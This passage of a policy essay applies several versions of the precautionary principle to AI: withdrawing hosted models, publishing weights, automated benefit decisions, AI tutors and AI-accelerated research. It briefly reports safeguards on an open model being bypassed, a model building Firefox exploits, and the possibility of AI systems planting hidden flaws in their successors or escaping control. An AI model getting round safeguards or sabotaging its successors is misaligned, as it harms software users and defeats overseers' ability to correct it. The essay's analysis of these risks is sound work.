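The advice would change if withdrawal became expensive. In June 2026, Anthropic took two hosted models offline within hours on US government orders. About two weeks later, officials allowed it to restore one of them, Mythos 5, to roughly 100 vetted organisations. The other, Fable 5, had been open to anyone, and SecureWorld's *Alert* reported that it was still offline with no date for its return. Anthropic could switch the models off easily, but a business that had rebuilt its work around Fable 5 would have found those weeks costly. An exit plan, such as a second supplier the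 business has already tested, reduces that cost. It also makes withdrawal more likely when needed, because fewer people have a reason to resist it.

### Publishing a model's weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run and modify the model. The UK's AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer who publishes the weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. The Chinese company Z.ai acknowledged this about its own GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

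The permanence of an open release is also part of its appeal. AISI points out that users of an open model can keep their data private and rely on a system that no supplier can change or discontinue. No official could have taken Fable 5 away from people who had their own copies. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the example of farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves without a phone signal. Their model is small enough to run on a phone, so withholding one very large model would do them little harm. It would do more harm to a hospital that wanted the best available model but couldn't send patients' records to another company.

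Withholding a model delays public access to its abilities only until someone else publishes an equally good one. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each open model's lag as the number of days since the release of the first publicly available closed model to match its overall score. The best open model in early December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind on December 1. By December 3 the lags had grown to 93 and 177 days, only because time had passed. A company with the leading closed model might therefore expect two to six months before people could download an equal. The leading companies may have had the same abilities privately for longer.

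Overall scores may not be the best guide to dangerous abilities. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, found a longer lag for GLM-5.3 on cybersecurity. AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months for two slightly older open models, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

A company that already publishes its models would gain less time by withholding one. If Kimi's developer had kept its weights private and every other open developer had trailed as far behind as Amazon, an equally good open model would have appeared 111 days later, in late February 2027. A closer competitor would have shortened that delay. Withholding a model gains no time if people can already download an equally good one.

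The value of the time gained by withholding a model depends on how people use it. Suppose publishing would bring benefits of 1 unit a month, and misuse would do 3 units of damage a month until defenders finish repairs six months from now. Publishing now causes a net loss of 12 over those six months. If the developer withholds the model and a rival publishes an equal one after four months, the loss is only 4, so withholding prevents a loss of 8. If the rival publishes after one month, withholding prevents a loss of only 2. But if misuse would do only 0.5 units of damage a month, withholding for four months forgoes a net benefit of 2. In this example, the better choice depends on whether the damage exceeds the benefit, and the rival's lag determines how much the choice matters.

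The example assumes that defenders make repairs equally fast either way, but they may need the model to find what needs repair. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that defenders with early access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3, which has similar abilities, arrived within five months of Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it sells a closed competitor, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open models.

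Finding a security flaw doesn't protect users until they install the fix. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 worked backwards from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. It produced working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. A few months of preparation may therefore help less than they seem to unless software companies also deliver fixes faster.

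The irreversible-harm principle fits this decision well because publishing a model's weights can't be undone. It supports withholding a dangerous model while defenders prepare. But a rival could release a similar model at any time, so withholding is worth only what defenders can accomplish before then. Under Steel's version, similarly, a developer far ahead of existing open models should hold the weights back, since there is good evidence of the danger and a few months' delay usually does less harm. A developer who isn't ahead can publish. This reasoning can fail when two developers have equally dangerous models, because each might decide that the other makes restraint pointless, and both would publish.

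Under Rio, a developer couldn't use a lack of proof that misuse will follow as a reason to skip safety tests. Rio doesn't settle whether months of restraint are cost-effective. If Wingspread required strong proof, it would keep nearly every capable model private, because no developer can show what strangers will do with their copies. Wingspread also covers harm from withholding a model. Axios reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used an open model from Z.ai to investigate a break-in after safeguards on American models blocked its requests. Wingspread gives no way to weigh that benefit against the attacks the same model makes easier.

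Gardiner's conditions for maximin could hold if a model might help someone build a biological weapon and an open version had few advantages over a hosted one. But if a rival may publish an equally capable model anyway, the worst case is the same whatever the developer does, so maximin gives no reason to choose one option over another.

Developers can still release a model in stages before publishing its weights. Z.ai gave vetted security partners two weeks to evaluate GLM-5.3 before releasing the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks is long enough for many tests but not for repairing much of the world's software. Anthropic planned to widen access to its Mythos models gradually, and estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced cybersecurity tools. It said that no developer, to its knowledge, had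 yet built safeguards strong enough for general release. The case for withholding weights would be much weaker if somebody invented safeguards that still worked after the weights were modified.

### Benefit decisions and teaching

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using an automated system called MiDAS to identify fraudulent claims. The state had good reason to automate this work because it was in financial trouble after a recession in which unemployment had peaked at 15.3 percent (University of Michigan's Ford School, 2024), and the agency planned to cut more than 400 jobs, about a third of its staff.

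MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud by 2015. A state review of 22,427 cases found that 93 percent of those the system had decided automatically were wrong, the Associated Press (2017) reported. The case is relevant because the agency replaced staff with software and then took nearly two years to stop relying on it, though MiDAS began years before today's language models and its error rate doesn't predict theirs. Australia introduced a similar system in 2016, and more than 20 percent of the people who received its letters owed nothing or much less than they were told, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Michigan’s MiDAS Unemployment System*.

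Waiting would have delayed the savings and let some real fraud continue. But Michigan could have discovered the errors by having an experienced caseworker recheck just ten automatic decisions chosen at random. If 93 percent of the decisions were wrong, the caseworker could have expected to find about nine mistakes. The agency also had a financial reason not to look, because its fund for penalties and interest grew from about $3 million to more than $69 million in a year.

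The state partly reversed course. By early 2016, employees were reviewing and issuing every fraud decision, a spokesperson said in The Guardian's *Inside Michigan's faulty unemployment system that hit thousands with fraud*. But the people it had wrongly accused waited nearly nine years for a settlement. When the coronavirus pandemic began, the agency's computer system flagged 540,000 of 1.7 million claims, which froze payments for weeks or months. Bridge Michigan reported that officials had known for years that the system was faulty. Some of those claims may have been fraudulent, but families with honest claims still had to pay rent while they waited.

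An agency can pay to keep experienced staff so that it can return to human decisions if the software fails. Suppose retaining a quarter of its caseworkers costs $5 million a year during a three-year trial. They could restore human decisions in six months, while hiring and training new people would take two years. If a failure does $3 million of damage a month, recovering 18 months sooner saves $54 million. Retaining the staff costs $15 million in total, so the agency should do it if the chance of failure is above about 28 percent, or at a lower chance if the staff would also notice the failure sooner. The staff need to keep deciding real cases, though, because they will lose their skills if they only click "approve" for three years.

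The irreversible-harm principle supports this payment because losing staff is the hardest part of the decision to undo. Rio would have added very little in 2013, when the agency had no particular warning to ignore. Wingspread's burden of proof would have been more useful, because the agency would have had to show that the system was accurate and consider alternatives. But Wingspread covers threats to health and the environment, so it applies to a wrongly refused payment only if someone first argues that poverty damages health.

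Maximin's answer depends on how officials describe the outcomes. For a single claimant, the worst result is a false accusation, which a person can make as easily as a computer. For the whole state, the worst result is tens of thousands of false accusations, which is more likely when one program decides every case. Either way, a state short of money cares a lot about the savings, so Gardiner's second condition probably fails.

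Steel's version requires officials to check whether the precaution does similar harm. If employees had to review every claim, people who had just lost their jobs might wait months for money. The agency could avoid this by letting software approve claims but leaving refusals and fraud accusations to employees. It would still make some mistaken payments, but those are easier to bear than mistaken penalties. The OECD describes a similar approach to software that advises doctors, in which regulators could restrict the software to certain procedures or to decisions under human supervision.

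Teaching is a harder case because rechecking ten files wouldn't reveal a mistake. A school might take years to find out that pupils with AI tutors had learned less, and those pupils couldn't get their school years back. By then, the school might also have lost the teachers it needed. It should therefore pay more to retain staff than a benefits agency with the same chance of failure, and keep teaching some classes without AI for comparison. Good evidence from other schools that pupils learn as much with AI tutors would reduce the premium.

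### AI that speeds up AI research

An AI laboratory can use its models to write code, propose experiments and train better models. Cotra reports that Anthropic told investors in early November 2026 that it might soon meet its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In its amended prospectus of November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. Waiting to use AI in this way would delay the benefits of better models and slow any safety research that used the same tools. But it would give people time to find out whether AI systems had introduced hidden flaws into their successors. They could also find out whether the acceleration extended to work without clear answers, which Lorica considers uncertain.

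Even people who can see such evidence may find it hard to interpret. METR reported that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from its assessment had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were still very uncertain about it.

Meanwhile, the time available for correction may shrink. Suppose a laboratory is two years away, at its current pace, from a model it couldn't control, and a thorough safety review takes six months. The laboratory has time for four reviews. If AI doubles the pace, it has time for two. If the pace then keeps doubling every year, it will reach that model in about nine months, which leaves time for only one.

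To fit in all four reviews, the laboratory would have to take the full two years, about fifteen months longer than it needed. In return for that delay, it would keep the option to stop. The laboratory could divide the delay into shorter pauses by scheduling reviews according to progress instead of the calendar. For example, it could pause after each fixed gain in its models' abilities until outside reviewers had reported.

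A laboratory also loses more by withdrawing its models as they improve. Cotra mentions that Anthropic staff informally estimate that internal models make them about twelve times as productive. If that were accurate, a laboratory that switched the models off would get about a twelfth as much done each day. It would keep whatever the models had already discovered, so switching them off wouldn't return it to where it started. Unless some researchers keep running experiments and reading AI-written code themselves, the laboratory might not be able to continue without the models.

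Maximin gives a clear answer only under unusual conditions. Nobody has reliable probabilities, but many people care a great deal about the possible gains, so Gardiner's second condition fails. A laboratory that slowed down alone also couldn't guarantee an acceptable worst case, because a rival might build the dangerous system anyway. If all the leading laboratories slowed down together, the worst case would improve, and people who cared little about faster progress could use maximin to choose slowing down.

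Under Rio, a laboratory could not wait for proof that it was losing control before acting, but it could still object to the cost of any particular measure. Wingspread goes further and requires an "open, informed and democratic" process, which is hard to achieve when a company redacts most of the important evidence. But Wingspread would also hold back AI tools for safety research until someone proved them safe, which might leave the next model more dangerous.

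The irreversible-harm principle supports accepting losses to slow down if people will learn something from reviews before the option expires. The acceptable loss should rise as the remaining time shrinks, until no review could finish in time. After that, waiting has no option value, and the only reason to stop is the danger itself. Steel's version would reject a pause by one company if there were equally good evidence that the pause would give the lead to a more reckless rival. It could still support outside reviews and agreed stopping points. If those proved too weak to meet the safety target, officials would have no consistent precaution left and would have to weigh the risks.

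The advice would change considerably if something such as a shortage of computing power limited the acceleration, or if AI could speed up safety reviews as much as it speeds up research. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year. If AI did speed up reviews that much, the laboratory in the example would still have time for four of them, but people would be relying on AI systems to find faults that the systems might share.

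### The advice compared

| Version | Chatbot update | Publishing weights | Benefit decisions | AI-accelerated research | Where it is silent or contradicts itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | Don't dismiss a serious warning for lack of proof | Test without waiting for proof of misuse | Little until errors appear | Act without waiting for proof of lost control | Picks no measure and leaves "cost-effective" open |
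| Wingspread | Show that the update is safe first | Withhold until the developer shows it is safe | Show accuracy and consider keeping human decisions, if health is at stake | Hold back until the company makes its case openly | Sets no standard of proof; can block urgent fixes and defenders' tools |
| Irreversible-harm | Release in stages and keep the old version | Withhold a dangerous model while defenders prepare | Keep experienced staff during a long trial | Slow down while reviews can still change the outcome | Gives no formula for the premium; pulls both ways if delay also does lasting harm |
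| Maximin under Gardiner's conditions | None, because the worst cases are equal | Withhold if the gains are minor and no rival will publish | Usually none, because savings matter | Slow down jointly, if people care little about faster progress | Its conditions often fail; the answer can depend on how people describe the outcomes |
| Steel's proportional version | Delay briefly for a targeted test | Withhold only if well ahead of existing open models | Let software approve claims and people refuse them | Outside reviews and stopping points tied to progress | Doesn't choose when launch and delay threaten similar harm on similar evidence |
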